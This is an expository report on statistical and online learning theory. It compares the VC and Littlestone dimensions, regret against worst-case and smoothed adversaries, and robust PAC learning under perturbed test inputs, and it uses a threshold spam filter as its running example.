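# Learning classifiers against an adversary: VC dimension, Littlestone dimension and smoothed data

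## The two dimensions and what an adversary may control

Statistical learning theory studies how much data a program needs to make reliable predictions. Its simplest problem is binary classification. Each input x, such as an email or an image, has one of two labels, 0 or 1, and a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. No finite amount of data could identify the best of all possible classifiers, so theorists fix a set of classifiers in advance, called the hypothesis class H, and compare the learner with the best classifier in H.

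How hard a class is to learn depends on how the examples are chosen. When they are drawn independently from one fixed source, the difficulty depends on the VC dimension, d, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. When an adversary picks them one by one, it depends on the Littlestone dimension, L, named after Nick Littlestone for his work in the late 1980s. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, but some very simple classes have d = 1 and infinite L. When an adversary has only partial control over the data, either dimension may determine the difficulty.

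The example throughout is a mail filter with a single numeric setting. The filter gives every message a score x between 0 and 1 and blocks the message if x is at least some cut-off θ. Label 1 means spam and label 0 means legitimate mail. The class H contains one classifier for each θ in [0,1]. Such rules are in everyday use. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, mention monitoring systems that check aircraft landing-gear actuators against fault thresholds, and algorithms that learn threshold splits from streams of data.

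### Independent data and the VC dimension

The standard model of learning from independent data is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives m labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. It must output a classifier whose probability of error on a fresh example is at most ε above that of the best classifier in H. It may fail with probability at most δ, because the sample may be unrepresentative. A class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, a single finite m is enough for every distribution.

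The rest of this report covers two versions of the problem. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H makes no errors. For the filter, this means that some cut-off has all spam at or above it and all legitimate mail below. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. If the best cut-off gets 5% of messages wrong, for instance, the learner's error rate has to come close to 5%. The most natural method in both settings is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training data.

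The VC dimension d of a class H is the size of the largest set of points that H shatters. H shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them, it contains a classifier that produces that labelling. The class of threshold filters shatters any single score strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a cut-off of 0.3 blocks a message that scores 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.7 lets it through. The class shatters no pair of scores, because no cut-off blocks the lower-scoring message and passes the higher-scoring one, so d = 1. Filters that block a band of scores between two cut-offs have d = 2, since a band can pick out any subset of two points but cannot contain the outer two of three points while leaving out the middle one.

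On a shattered set, the labels of some points carry no information about the labels of the others, and a class with large shattered sets therefore needs more examples. The fundamental theorem of PAC learning makes this exact. As Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, state it, a class is PAC learnable if and only if d is finite, and both conditions are equivalent to a uniform law of large numbers, under which sample frequencies approach the true probabilities for all members of the class at once. The number of examples needed in the agnostic setting is, up to a constant factor,

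(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

In the realizable setting, ε replaces ε². For the threshold filter with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives roughly 400 examples in the realizable case and 40,000 in the agnostic case, each times a constant. These numbers do not depend on the distribution of the scores.

### The round-by-round game and regret

Independence is a strong assumption for a mail filter, because spammers react to the filter. Online learning drops this assumption. The learner and an adversary play T rounds. In each round t, the adversary chooses a labelled example (xₜ, yₜ) and shows the learner only xₜ. The learner predicts a label, and the adversary then reveals yₜ. There is no separate training phase, so the learner is tested on every example and then learns from it.

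With no fixed distribution, there is no "probability of error" to minimize, as Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, point out. The usual yardstick is regret. Write M for the number of mistakes the learner makes over the T rounds, and M(h) for the number that a fixed classifier h would have made on the same examples. Then

regret = M − min M(h),

where the minimum runs over all h in H. A class is online learnable if some learner keeps its expected regret growing more slowly than T against every adversary, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. This is a relative standard. If the best fixed cut-off gets 300 messages wrong out of 1,000, a learner with a regret of 20 gets 320 wrong. In the realizable setting the minimum is zero, and regret is simply the number of mistakes.

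Adversaries also differ in what they can react to. An oblivious adversary fixes its choices before the first round. It may know the learner's algorithm, but not the outcomes of the algorithm's coin flips. An adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing everything that has happened so far. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) note in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that on worst-case sequences this distinction matters only for randomized learners, since an adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can work out its predictions in advance. The distinction matters more when the adversary's own inputs are partly random, because an adaptive adversary also sees which inputs were drawn.

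The two cases usually come with two definitions of regret, which Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, write out separately. With E for the expected value, they are

oblivious regret = E[M] − min E[M(h)],

adaptive regret = E[M − min M(h)].

Oblivious regret compares the learner with the classifier that is best on average, while adaptive regret compares it with the classifier that is best on the data that occurred. For the same learner and adversary, adaptive regret is at least as large as oblivious regret, so a bound on it is the stronger guarantee. Papers do not always state which of the two they bound.

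### Shattering a tree

The Littlestone dimension replaces the shattered set with a shattered tree. This is a complete binary tree of depth k with an input at each branching point. The label of the current input, 0 or 1, determines which of two inputs comes next, so each of the 2ᵏ sequences of labels corresponds to a different path from the root. H shatters the tree if, for every path, some classifier in H gives all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters trees of every depth.

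One tree of depth two for the filter starts with the score 0.5. If the label there is 1, the next score is 0.25, and if it is 0, the next score is 0.75. The cut-offs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 produce the label sequences 1-1, 1-0, 0-1 and 0-0, respectively. Every path has a matching cut-off, so the filter shatters this tree even though it cannot shatter any pair of scores.

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines the VC dimension d as the depth of the deepest shattered tree in which every path contains the same instances in the same order. The Littlestone dimension L is defined the same way but without this restriction on the paths, so d is at most L.

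For thresholds, a questioner gains a great deal by choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose the questions are fixed in advance as 0.25 and then 0.5. If the message at 0.25 is spam, the message at 0.5 must be spam too, and the second question is wasted. A questioner who can wait for the first answer can always avoid this. After every label, the cut-offs that remain possible form an interval, and a score in the middle of that interval could still get either label. An interval of real numbers always has a middle, so the questions never run out and L is infinite. An adversary can therefore force any learner into infinitely many mistakes on thresholds, even when one of the cut-offs fits the whole sequence (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*).

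The questions in this argument are "adaptive" in that they depend on the earlier labels, but the adversary does not need to watch the learner. It can flip a coin for every label before the game begins and write down the matching path through the tree. Any learner then errs in half of the rounds on average, while some cut-off makes no mistakes. This is why, as Blanchard and Kpotufe note, a finite Littlestone dimension is the condition for learnability against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries when the data are otherwise unrestricted.

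Littlestone showed that when L is finite, the best deterministic learner in the realizable setting makes at most L mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. In the agnostic setting, the optimal regret for finite L is of order √(LT). Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved the lower bound in 2009, along with an upper bound that was too large by a logarithmic factor. Alon and colleagues removed that factor in 2021.

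Although thresholds have infinite L, a practical filter can have finite L. Daga and Ramu recall that a class with c different cut-offs has L equal to log₂ c rounded down, so a filter restricted to a million possible cut-offs has L = 19. More generally, L is at most log₂ of the number of classifiers in H. Rakhlin and colleagues attribute the difficulty with thresholds to the "infinite resolution" of the adversary's sequence, and they consider it unreasonable to give a real opponent that power. Some infinite classes also have finite L. For example, the class of blocklists with at most k addresses has L = k, however many addresses exist. Blanchard and Kpotufe nevertheless call classes with finite L "somewhat contrived", because requiring finite L excludes even linear classifiers with real-valued settings, of which thresholds are the one-dimensional case.

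### Three adversaries facing the same filter

Published results use the word "adversary" for opponents with very different powers. The mail filter can face each of them.

Take first a spammer who tampers with messages only after training is over. The filter learns from messages drawn independently from a fixed distribution, with correct scores and labels. At test time a fresh message comes from the same distribution, and the spammer may then shift its score by up to 0.05. A perturbation map U describes this power: for each input x, U(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker may put in its place, here the scores between x − 0.05 and x + 0.05. For images, a common choice of U lets every pixel value change by a small fixed amount. The learner knows U, and its aim is a low robust error, defined for a classifier h as

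robust error = the probability that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x).

A classifier therefore counts as correct on a message only if it labels every permitted version correctly. "Realizable" now means that some classifier in H has zero robust error. If spam can score as low as 0.52 and legitimate mail as high as 0.48, a cut-off of 0.5 makes no ordinary errors, but no cut-off has zero robust error when the adversary can shift scores by 0.05 in either direction.

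For this adversary, the VC dimension d is still the right measure. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, for every perturbation map, the number of examples needed is of the same order as in ordinary PAC learning. The best earlier bound had been one from 2019 that could be exponential in d, until Montasser (2026) proved a linear bound in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. A proper learner must output a member of H, and for some classes with d = 1 every proper learner fails. The general guarantee therefore needs an improper learner, which may output a classifier outside H, such as a majority vote over several classifiers.

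This difficulty does not arise for the mail filter. A cut-off blocks every permitted version of a spam message if it blocks the lowest-scoring one, and it passes every permitted version of a legitimate message if it passes the highest-scoring one. Learning a robust cut-off is therefore the same as learning an ordinary one after subtracting 0.05 from the score of every spam message and adding 0.05 to the score of every legitimate message.

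A second spammer chooses every message in the stream, seeing whether each one gets through before composing the next. No distribution generates the messages, the learner has no clean training set, and no map U limits how far a message may move. This is the unrestricted round-by-round game, in which L governs the achievable regret. For real-valued cut-offs, no learner can keep its regret below a fixed fraction of the rounds.

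Results about one of these spammers do not carry over to the other. The infinite Littlestone dimension of thresholds does not prevent training a filter that withstands shifted test messages. The theorem on robust error does not apply to a company that retrains its filter every night on that day's spam, which spammers wrote after studying the filter's decisions from the day before. The theorem's main assumption fails there because the training data are no longer independent draws from the distribution on which the filter will be tested.

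The third spammer also acts in every round but has imperfect aim. It chooses a probability distribution for the next score, and chance draws the score from it. The restriction is that the distribution must not be too concentrated. Fix a base measure μ, which is a reference distribution over inputs, such as the uniform distribution on [0,1]. The adversary is σ-smooth if the distribution μₜ that it chooses in each round satisfies

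μₜ(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ for every set A of inputs.

At σ = 1 the adversary must use μ itself, and as σ approaches 0 the restriction disappears. If the spammer can aim for any score but the result lands uniformly at random in a window of width 0.01 around the target, then σ = 0.01 with respect to the uniform distribution. The adversary still has full control of the labels, but Rakhlin and colleagues found that when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the problem has the same complexity as ordinary statistical learning however the adversary picks the labels.

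The idea comes from the study of algorithms. The simplex method solves linear programs, which maximize a linear quantity under linear constraints. It is fast in practice, yet for nearly every standard version of it researchers have constructed inputs that take exponentially many steps. The average running time over random inputs is better, but it is unconvincing as a measure because real problems do not look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure between the worst case and the average. An adversary picks the worst input, a little Gaussian noise is then added to its numbers, and the analyst bounds the expected running time on the result. They proved that a version of the simplex method then needs only polynomial time in the size of the problem and in 1/s, where s, the noise scale, is the standard deviation of the noise. Their first bound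 grew as the 30th power of 1/s. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, have since reduced this to the square root of 1/s, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Rakhlin and colleagues applied the idea to online learning, with regret in place of running time. They showed that thresholds become learnable when noise blurs each of the adversary's inputs, even if the noise is exponentially small in T. So little noise is enough because the adversary can follow the tree for only roughly log₂(1/σ) levels before it can no longer reliably place a score inside the interval of possible cut-offs. With σ = 0.01 and a uniform base measure, ten labels leave an interval about 0.001 wide, and the adversary can land a score inside it with probability at most 0.1. After twenty labels the probability is at most 0.0001. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that learnability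 against smooth adversaries, including adaptive ones, extends well beyond thresholds, with regret that depends on d and log(1/σ).

The table compares the three opponents. The bounds for perturbed test inputs come from Hanneke and Shaeiri, the regret bound for worst-case sequences from Alon and colleagues, and the smoothed bound from Haghtalab and colleagues. All omit constant factors, and the smoothed bound also omits factors logarithmic in T.

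| Adversary | What it controls | Governing quantity | Guarantee | Real-valued cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbs test inputs | Which point of U(x) replaces each test input; all data are independent draws | d | Robust error within ε of the best after (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples if realizable, (d + log(1/δ))/ε² if agnostic | Learnable, d = 1 |
| Chooses the whole sequence | Every input and every label | L | At most L mistakes if realizable, regret √(LT) if agnostic | Not learnable, L infinite |
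| Chooses smooth distributions | The distribution of each input, within the limit that σ sets, and every label | d, with a dependence on log(1/σ) | Regret √(dT log(1/σ)) | Learnable for every σ > 0 |

Regret can be compared with sample size by averaging it over rounds. A regret of √(dT) over T rounds is an average excess of √(d/T) mistakes per round, which falls to ε once T reaches d/ε², the same order as the agnostic sample size. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) describes the two extremes as regret of order √(dT) when the adversary can use only one distribution and √(LT) when it can use any distribution, where L is typically infinite.

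Between those extremes, √(dT log(1/σ)) grows slowly as σ shrinks and the adversary can aim more precisely. For the mail filter over 10,000 rounds, it is about 215 mistakes at σ = 0.01 and about 370 at σ = 0.000001, a value ten thousand times smaller.

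## Computing what a worst-case sequence can force

When some classifier in H fits all the labels, L is the most mistakes that a spammer who writes every message can force on the best deterministic filter. For many classes the calculation of L is short, and for thresholds it is a binary search.

### Binary search as an attack

The standard example comes from *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988). Suppose the filter's scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 and its cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, where a cut-off of 1,024 blocks nothing. This class has 1,024 classifiers and d = 1. The adversary keeps a list of the cut-offs that fit every label so far. In each round it sends a message whose score splits the list in half, waits for the prediction, and announces the opposite label.

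The first message scores 512. If the filter blocks it, the adversary declares it legitimate, and the cut-offs 513 to 1,024 remain. If the filter lets it through, the adversary declares it spam, and the cut-offs 1 to 512 remain. The next message scores 768 in the first case and 256 in the second. Each round halves the number of remaining cut-offs, from 1,024 at the start to one after ten rounds. The filter has then made ten mistakes, but the last cut-off agrees with all ten labels, so the sequence is realizable.

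A filter that uses the halving algorithm predicts the label that most of the remaining cut-offs give, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Ten mistakes reduce 1,024 cut-offs to one, so no adversary can force an eleventh.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any class with finite L. Write H(x, y) for the members of H that give input x the label y. Then

L(H) = 1 + max min( L(H(x, 0)), L(H(x, 1)) ),

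where the maximum runs over all inputs x on which members of H disagree, and a class with one member has L = 0. The adversary looks for an input that leaves a rich set of classifiers whichever label it announces. Daga and Ramu apply the formula to c cut-offs. Every score splits them into two groups, the smaller of which has at most c/2 members, so the middle is the best place to split and L is log₂ c rounded down.

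With real-valued scores the list never runs out, so the number of mistakes has no limit. The adversary can force this only because it controls the order of the messages. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, a 2024 paper on learners that choose which point comes next, gives the corresponding number for real-valued thresholds as two.

### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

The halving algorithm counts classifiers, but for some classes the count is a poor guide to how many mistakes a sequence can force. Littlestone gave an example with nine functions on eight points, which we can treat as nine possible rules for filtering eight senders. Five of the rules each block exactly one of the first five senders. The other four all block the sixth sender, with one rule for each of the four ways to block or allow the seventh and eighth.

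Suppose the first message comes from the sixth sender. Five of the nine rules let it through, so the halving algorithm does too. If the message was spam, the four surviving rules include every possible labeling of the seventh and eighth senders, so the adversary can force two more mistakes, for a total of three. A filter that blocks the first message does better. If the message was legitimate, only the five single-sender rules survive, and they allow only one more mistake.

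Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) makes this choice by comparing Littlestone dimensions instead of numbers of classifiers:

1. Start with V = H. Throughout, V is the set of classifiers that fit every label so far.
2. When an input x arrives, split V into V₀, the classifiers that label x as 0, and V₁, those that label it as 1.
3. Compute L(V₀) and L(V₁), with −1 as the value for an empty set.
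4. Predict the label whose set has the larger dimension, or 0 if they are equal.
5. When the true label y arrives, replace V with V₀ or V₁ accordingly.

On a realizable sequence SOA makes at most L mistakes, because every mistake lowers the dimension of V by at least one. Suppose V has dimension k and the surviving set still has dimension k after SOA errs on x. SOA predicts the label whose set has the larger dimension, so the set for the predicted label must also have dimension at least k. Each set therefore shatters a tree of depth k. A new root x with one of these trees under each label forms a tree of depth k + 1 that V shatters, which contradicts V having dimension k.

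Correct predictions cannot raise the dimension, because V only loses members. The dimension also cannot fall below zero, because the classifier that fits the whole sequence stays in V. The dimension starts at L, so it can fall at most L times. Littlestone proved this for finite classes, and Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009), stated it for every class with finite L.

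To prove the matching lower bound, the adversary walks down a shattered tree of depth L. At each node, it presents the node's input, announces the opposite of the learner's prediction, and follows that label's branch. After L rounds the learner has made L mistakes. By the definition of shattering, some classifier in H gives all the labels along the path, so the sequence is realizable. The attack on the 1,024 cut-offs is this walk with L = 10.

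Randomizing predictions can at most halve the number of forced mistakes, as Ben-David and colleagues note, because an adversary that chooses labels by coin flip still forces L/2 mistakes on average. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) introduced a variant of the Littlestone dimension that exactly equals the lowest expected number of mistakes a randomized learner can guarantee.

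A mistake bound doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one familiar input any number of times before presenting a new one. A filter with L = 10 may therefore make no mistakes for a year and still make ten later.

### When no classifier fits every label

SOA fails as soon as one label is wrong, because it then discards the best classifier for good. Thomas Cover observed a more basic obstacle in the agnostic setting in 1965. If a class contains only the rules "block everything" and "block nothing", and the adversary can choose each label after seeing the prediction, the adversary can make the learner err in all T rounds. One of the two rules is right in at least half of the rounds, so the regret is at least T/2. Agnostic guarantees therefore require the adversary to fix each label before the prediction, and the learner to randomize.

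For a finite class of N classifiers, the learner can use weighted majority voting. Every classifier starts with weight 1, and the learner multiplies a classifier's weight by a fixed factor below 1 each time that classifier errs. The learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by classifiers that predict 1. With the right factor, the expected regret is at most √(½ T ln N). For the 1,024 cut-offs and 10,000 messages, this bound is about 186 mistakes.

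An infinite class has too many members to weight one by one. Ben-David and colleagues replaced them with a finite list of "experts", one for each way of choosing at most L of the T rounds. An expert runs SOA but flips its prediction in the chosen rounds, and it updates V as if its own output were the true label. Now take any h in H. If h supplied the labels, SOA would err in at most L rounds, and the expert that flips exactly those rounds reproduces h on the whole sequence. The list therefore contains a copy of the best classifier. Since it has at most about Tᴸ entries, weighted voting over it gives a regret of at most

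√(½ L T ln T).

They also proved that no learner can guarantee regret below √(LT/8). Their adversary divides the T rounds into L blocks. In each block, it repeats a single input from the shattered tree and labels it by coin flips, so the learner is wrong half the time on average. The adversary then follows the branch for the block's majority label to reach the next input. Some classifier in H agrees with the majority label in every block, and in a block of k rounds it makes at least √(k/8) fewer mistakes than the learner on average. Adding up L blocks of T/L rounds each gives √(LT/8). For the 1,024 cut-offs, this is about 112 mistakes over 10,000 messages, so the best achievable regret is between 112 and 186.

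The general upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of order √(ln T). Ben-David and colleagues believed L was the right measure of worst-case regret but warned that the logarithm might "hide a surprise". Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari later derived the same two bounds from sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how well H can match coin-flip labels along a tree of inputs, but they could not remove the logarithm either.

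Alon and colleagues removed it by studying a sampling problem. An adversary produces a stream of items, a sampler keeps some of them at random, and the adversary sees which ones were kept before choosing the next. They proved that a sample of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε² items still estimates the frequency of every set in the class to within ε. This is the agnostic PAC formula with L in place of d. Their proof bounds the sequential Rademacher complexity, and the same bound yields the optimal regret of order √(LT).

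Regret of this size is a worst case over label sequences, and milder label errors cost much less. If the best of N classifiers makes at most M* mistakes, weighted voting makes at most

M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N

mistakes on average, for any number of rounds. With 1,024 cut-offs and M* = 100, the total is about 144. Random errors are milder still. Suppose that one cut-off is correct and each label is wrong independently with probability at most 25%. Another bound by Ben-David and colleagues then limits the filter to about 52 mistakes, measured against the correct labels, even if thousands of the labels it sees are wrong.

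### Small d does not imply small L

Some infinite classes have equal VC and Littlestone dimensions, such as the class of blocklists with at most k addresses. Every subset of k distinct addresses is a valid blocklist, so any such k addresses form a shattered set. Both d and L are therefore at least k. For the upper bound, consider a filter that blocks an address only after receiving spam from it. Each mistake reveals a new address on the true list, which has at most k, so the filter makes at most k mistakes and d = L = k.

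*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of classifiers that assign label 1 to a single real number and 0 to all others. This class is infinite, but L = 1.

Halfspaces, or linear classifiers, multiply each feature of an input by a weight and output 1 if the sum reaches a set value. With n real-valued features, their d is only n + 1, but their L is infinite. Along any line through the feature space they act as cut-offs, so the adversary can restrict its inputs to that line and run the binary search there. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) states the general rule that a class containing k cut-offs along some ordering of k inputs has L of at least log₂ k, rounded down. Conversely, a class with large L must contain a long chain of cut-offs, though its length may be only about log₂ L. A class therefore has infinite L exactly when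 it contains chains of cut-offs of every length.

Daga and Ramu computed L exactly for filters that block a band of scores. On the scores 1 to 1,023, their formula gives L = 18. Once a message inside the band has appeared, the adversary can run a separate binary search for each end. If that message scores 512, each end has 512 possible positions, and the adversary can force nine mistakes in each search. The best learner already predicts label 1 at 512, so that message adds no mistake. A more obvious method waits for the first blocked message and then searches for both ends, but for about half of all domain sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force one more mistake on it than on the best learner.

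| Class | d | L on scores 1 to 1,023 | L on real-valued scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | 1 | 10 | Infinite |
| Bands between two cut-offs | 2 | 18 | Infinite |
| At most three listed scores | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### Does finite precision remove the problem?

Computers store scores with finite precision, so L is finite in practice. A 32-bit score has at most 2³² values, so there are at most 2³² + 1 different cut-offs and L is at most 32. Using 64-bit scores raises the limit only to 64.

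This objection is sound for a single cut-off. If some cut-off fits all the labels, the filter makes at most 32 mistakes however long the stream runs. In the agnostic setting, the best regret over 10,000 messages is between 200 and 333, by the bounds above. Learning a cut-off also takes little computation. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) uses thresholds over b-bit inputs as an example of an efficiently learnable class, since binary search makes few mistakes and takes little time per round. Weighted voting is also manageable, because all cut-offs between two neighbouring observed scores have made the same errors and can share one weight.

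The reply is much weaker for classifiers with many features. On a domain of N inputs, a class with VC dimension d contains at most (eN/d)ᵈ different classifiers, by a bound due to Norbert Sauer. Therefore

L ≤ d log₂(eN/d).

With n features of b bits each, N is 2 to the power bn, and the bound is roughly dbn. For halfspaces with 100 features of 32 bits each, the bound is about 323,000 mistakes.

The true value may be lower, but it is at least 3,200. The adversary can force this many mistakes with halfspaces that output 1 when the weighted sum of the features reaches 1, by sending only inputs with a single non-zero feature. The weight on that feature then sets a cut-off for its value. Because the 100 weights can vary independently, the adversary can run 100 separate binary searches and force 32 mistakes in each. Daga and Ramu prove more generally that Littlestone dimensions add up when independent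 classes act on separate sets of inputs. In the agnostic setting, L = 3,200 means a regret of at least about 2,000 in 10,000 rounds.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features of 8 bits, so the same attack forces about 1.2 million consecutive mistakes on any deterministic learner, even though some linear classifier labels every image correctly. Each of these images is black except for one colour value in one pixel. A finite L therefore guarantees little unless the stream is far longer than L. Doubling the number of bits per feature doubles the number of mistakes this attack forces, whereas the PAC sample size depends only on d. Assuming that inputs keep a margin from the decision boundary can remove the mistake bound's dependence on the number of bits.

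SOA is also hard to compute, because it has to calculate two Littlestone dimensions in every round. For a class given as an explicit list, calculating the Littlestone dimension is at least as hard as calculating the VC dimension. Daga and Ramu mention an exact method that takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any fixed power of the list's length. This method does not help with halfspaces on 100 features, because nobody could write down the list. The agnostic algorithm has the same problem, because the bound Tᴸ on its number of experts is 10¹²⁸ when L = 32 and T = 10,000.

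Another kind of learner needs less computation because it never computes L and only calls a program that finds a classifier consistent with the data. Daga and Ramu report that Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer designed such a learner with a mistake bound of order 256ᴸ and proved that learners of this kind cannot in general guarantee fewer than 3ᴸ mistakes. When L = 10, 3ᴸ is 59,049, whereas SOA makes at most ten mistakes.

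Fast algorithms with good mistake bounds exist for some structured classes. Littlestone's Winnow learns filters that block a message if it contains any of k trigger words from a vocabulary of n. It gives every word a weight of 1 and blocks a message when the weights of its words add up to more than n/2. When it lets spam through, it doubles the weights of the words in that message, and when it blocks legitimate mail, it sets the weights of that message's words to zero. Its running time per message is proportional to n, and it makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. With ten trigger words in a vocabulary of 100,000, Winnow makes at most 334 mistakes, while Littlestone's lower bound implies that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 130.

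## Learning from independent data when test inputs are perturbed

A spammer who can only alter test messages cannot exploit an infinite Littlestone dimension the way one who writes every message can, because the two differ in what their choices can depend on.

Suppose first that the attacker fixes, before training, one replacement φ(x) from U(x) for every input x. The altered examples (φ(x), y) are then independent draws from a single distribution, like the originals. The altered classifiers, which give x the label h(φ(x)), have VC dimension at most d, because if they shatter a set of inputs, H shatters the replacements of those inputs. Learning against this attacker is therefore ordinary PAC learning.

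A real attacker sees the trained classifier before choosing a replacement, so the choice can depend on the training data. The usual training method can then fail, and the learner may have to train many classifiers and combine them.

### Why picking one classifier from H can fail

The natural method is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Adversarial training, the most successful defence in practice, approximates RERM by training a neural network on perturbed inputs that it currently misclassifies.

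The usual justification for ERM is uniform convergence, the uniform law of large numbers in the fundamental theorem. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that uniform convergence can fail for robust error even when d = 1.

Their construction starts from m inputs with label 1 whose perturbation sets U(x) do not overlap. The class contains one classifier, h_B, for each subset B of these inputs. h_B has one weak point in U(x) for each input x in B, and it labels its weak points 0 and everything else 1. No two classifiers share a weak point. With m = 3, there are eight classifiers, and each perturbation set contains four weak points, one for each subset that includes its input.

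This class shatters no pair of points, so d is at most 1. Two weak points of the same classifier always get the same label, two weak points of different classifiers never both get the label 0, and a point that is not a weak point of any classifier always gets the label 1. But h_B makes a robust error on exactly the inputs in B, so the robust errors on the m inputs can form any of the 2ᵐ possible patterns. Robust error therefore behaves like the error of a class with VC dimension m, and m can be as large as we like.

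A construction that makes every proper learner fail starts with 3m inputs and keeps only the classifiers that are vulnerable at exactly m of them. The data are drawn uniformly from 2m of these inputs, and the learner is not told which ones. The classifier in this class that is vulnerable at the m unused inputs has zero robust error.

With m = 1,000, a sample of 1,000 examples includes at most 1,000 of the 2,000 inputs in use. A proper learner must output a classifier with 1,000 vulnerable inputs. Even if all of these are outside the sample, at least half of the inputs outside the sample are in use, and the learner has no information about which ones. On average, at least 500 of the 2,000 inputs in use are therefore vulnerable, a robust error of at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for every m, some choice of the 2m inputs makes the learner's robust error exceed 1/8 with probability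 at least 1/7.

They then combined the classes for all values of m into one class, with a separate set of inputs for each m. A classifier built for one value of m labels the inputs for every other value 0, so it is useless on them. The combined class still has d = 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

In this example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers built for the same m has zero robust error, although the vote is not in H. Each weak point belongs to only one classifier, so the vote gives the label 1 to every permitted version of every input in use.

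### The 2019 learner and its exponential bound

Montasser and colleagues proved in the same paper that an improper learner succeeds for every class with finite d and every U. Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the training data with on the order of d examples and lists the resulting classifiers. It then considers all permitted versions of all training inputs. There may be infinitely many, but two versions with the same training label are interchangeable if every classifier on the list classifies them the same way, so a finite set of representatives is enough.

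The learner then uses boosting, which trains classifiers in succession and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. For any weighting of the representatives, some classifier on the list has a weighted error below 1/3. Boosting combines such classifiers so that, on each representative, at least 5/9 of them are correct. Their majority vote makes no robust errors on the training data.

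To show that the vote also works on new data, the proof uses sample compression. If k of the m training examples determine a classifier, and it makes no robust errors on the rest, the rest serve as a test set. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is then at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

The value of k depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every pattern of 0s and 1s occurs at some input. A random selection of order d* classifiers from the boosted vote is enough to preserve the majority at every input. Each of these classifiers depends on order d examples, so k is of order d·d*.

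For linear classifiers d* is about the same as d, but in general it can be as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1. With d = 10, d* can reach 2,047, so d·d* can reach 20,470. The formula then requires about three million examples for a robust error of 0.1, even with all hidden constants set to 1. The learner is also slow, since it makes on the order of mᵈ calls to RERM and needs time and memory on the order of m to the power d·d*.

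Montasser and colleagues asked whether the dependence on d could be linear and suggested bagging as a possible improper method. Six years later, Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner still described the available methods as "rather involved and impractical" in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025).

### Why bagging works

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and lets the results vote. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging RERMs achieves the linear bound in the realizable setting. Given n training examples, the algorithm repeats three steps:

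1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on the drawn examples and store the classifier it returns.

After on the order of d* + log(1/δ) repetitions, the stored classifiers vote on each new input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust error is at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Voting takes away most of the attacker's extra power because the attacker must find one version of x that fools about half of the classifiers at once. Without voting, the attacker only needs a version that fools the single classifier in use, and each classifier in the construction above has its own weak points.

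Montasser makes this precise by imagining RERM trained on many independent samples of size n. For a test example (x, y), let a(x, y) be the largest share of the resulting classifiers that a single z in U(x) can fool. The z that achieves this share depends on the distribution of trained classifiers, but not on any particular training sample. The attacker is therefore again like one who commits to a replacement φ(x) in advance.

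A RERM classifier with no robust errors on its training examples is right on every permitted version of them, including their replacements under φ. A known result for classifiers that fit their training data then shows that the average of a(x, y)² is at most a constant times d/n. An attack on the vote succeeds only where a(x, y) is at least 1/2, so the share of test examples on which it succeeds is also at most a constant times d/n. The rest of the proof replaces the imaginary independent samples with resamples from one data set.

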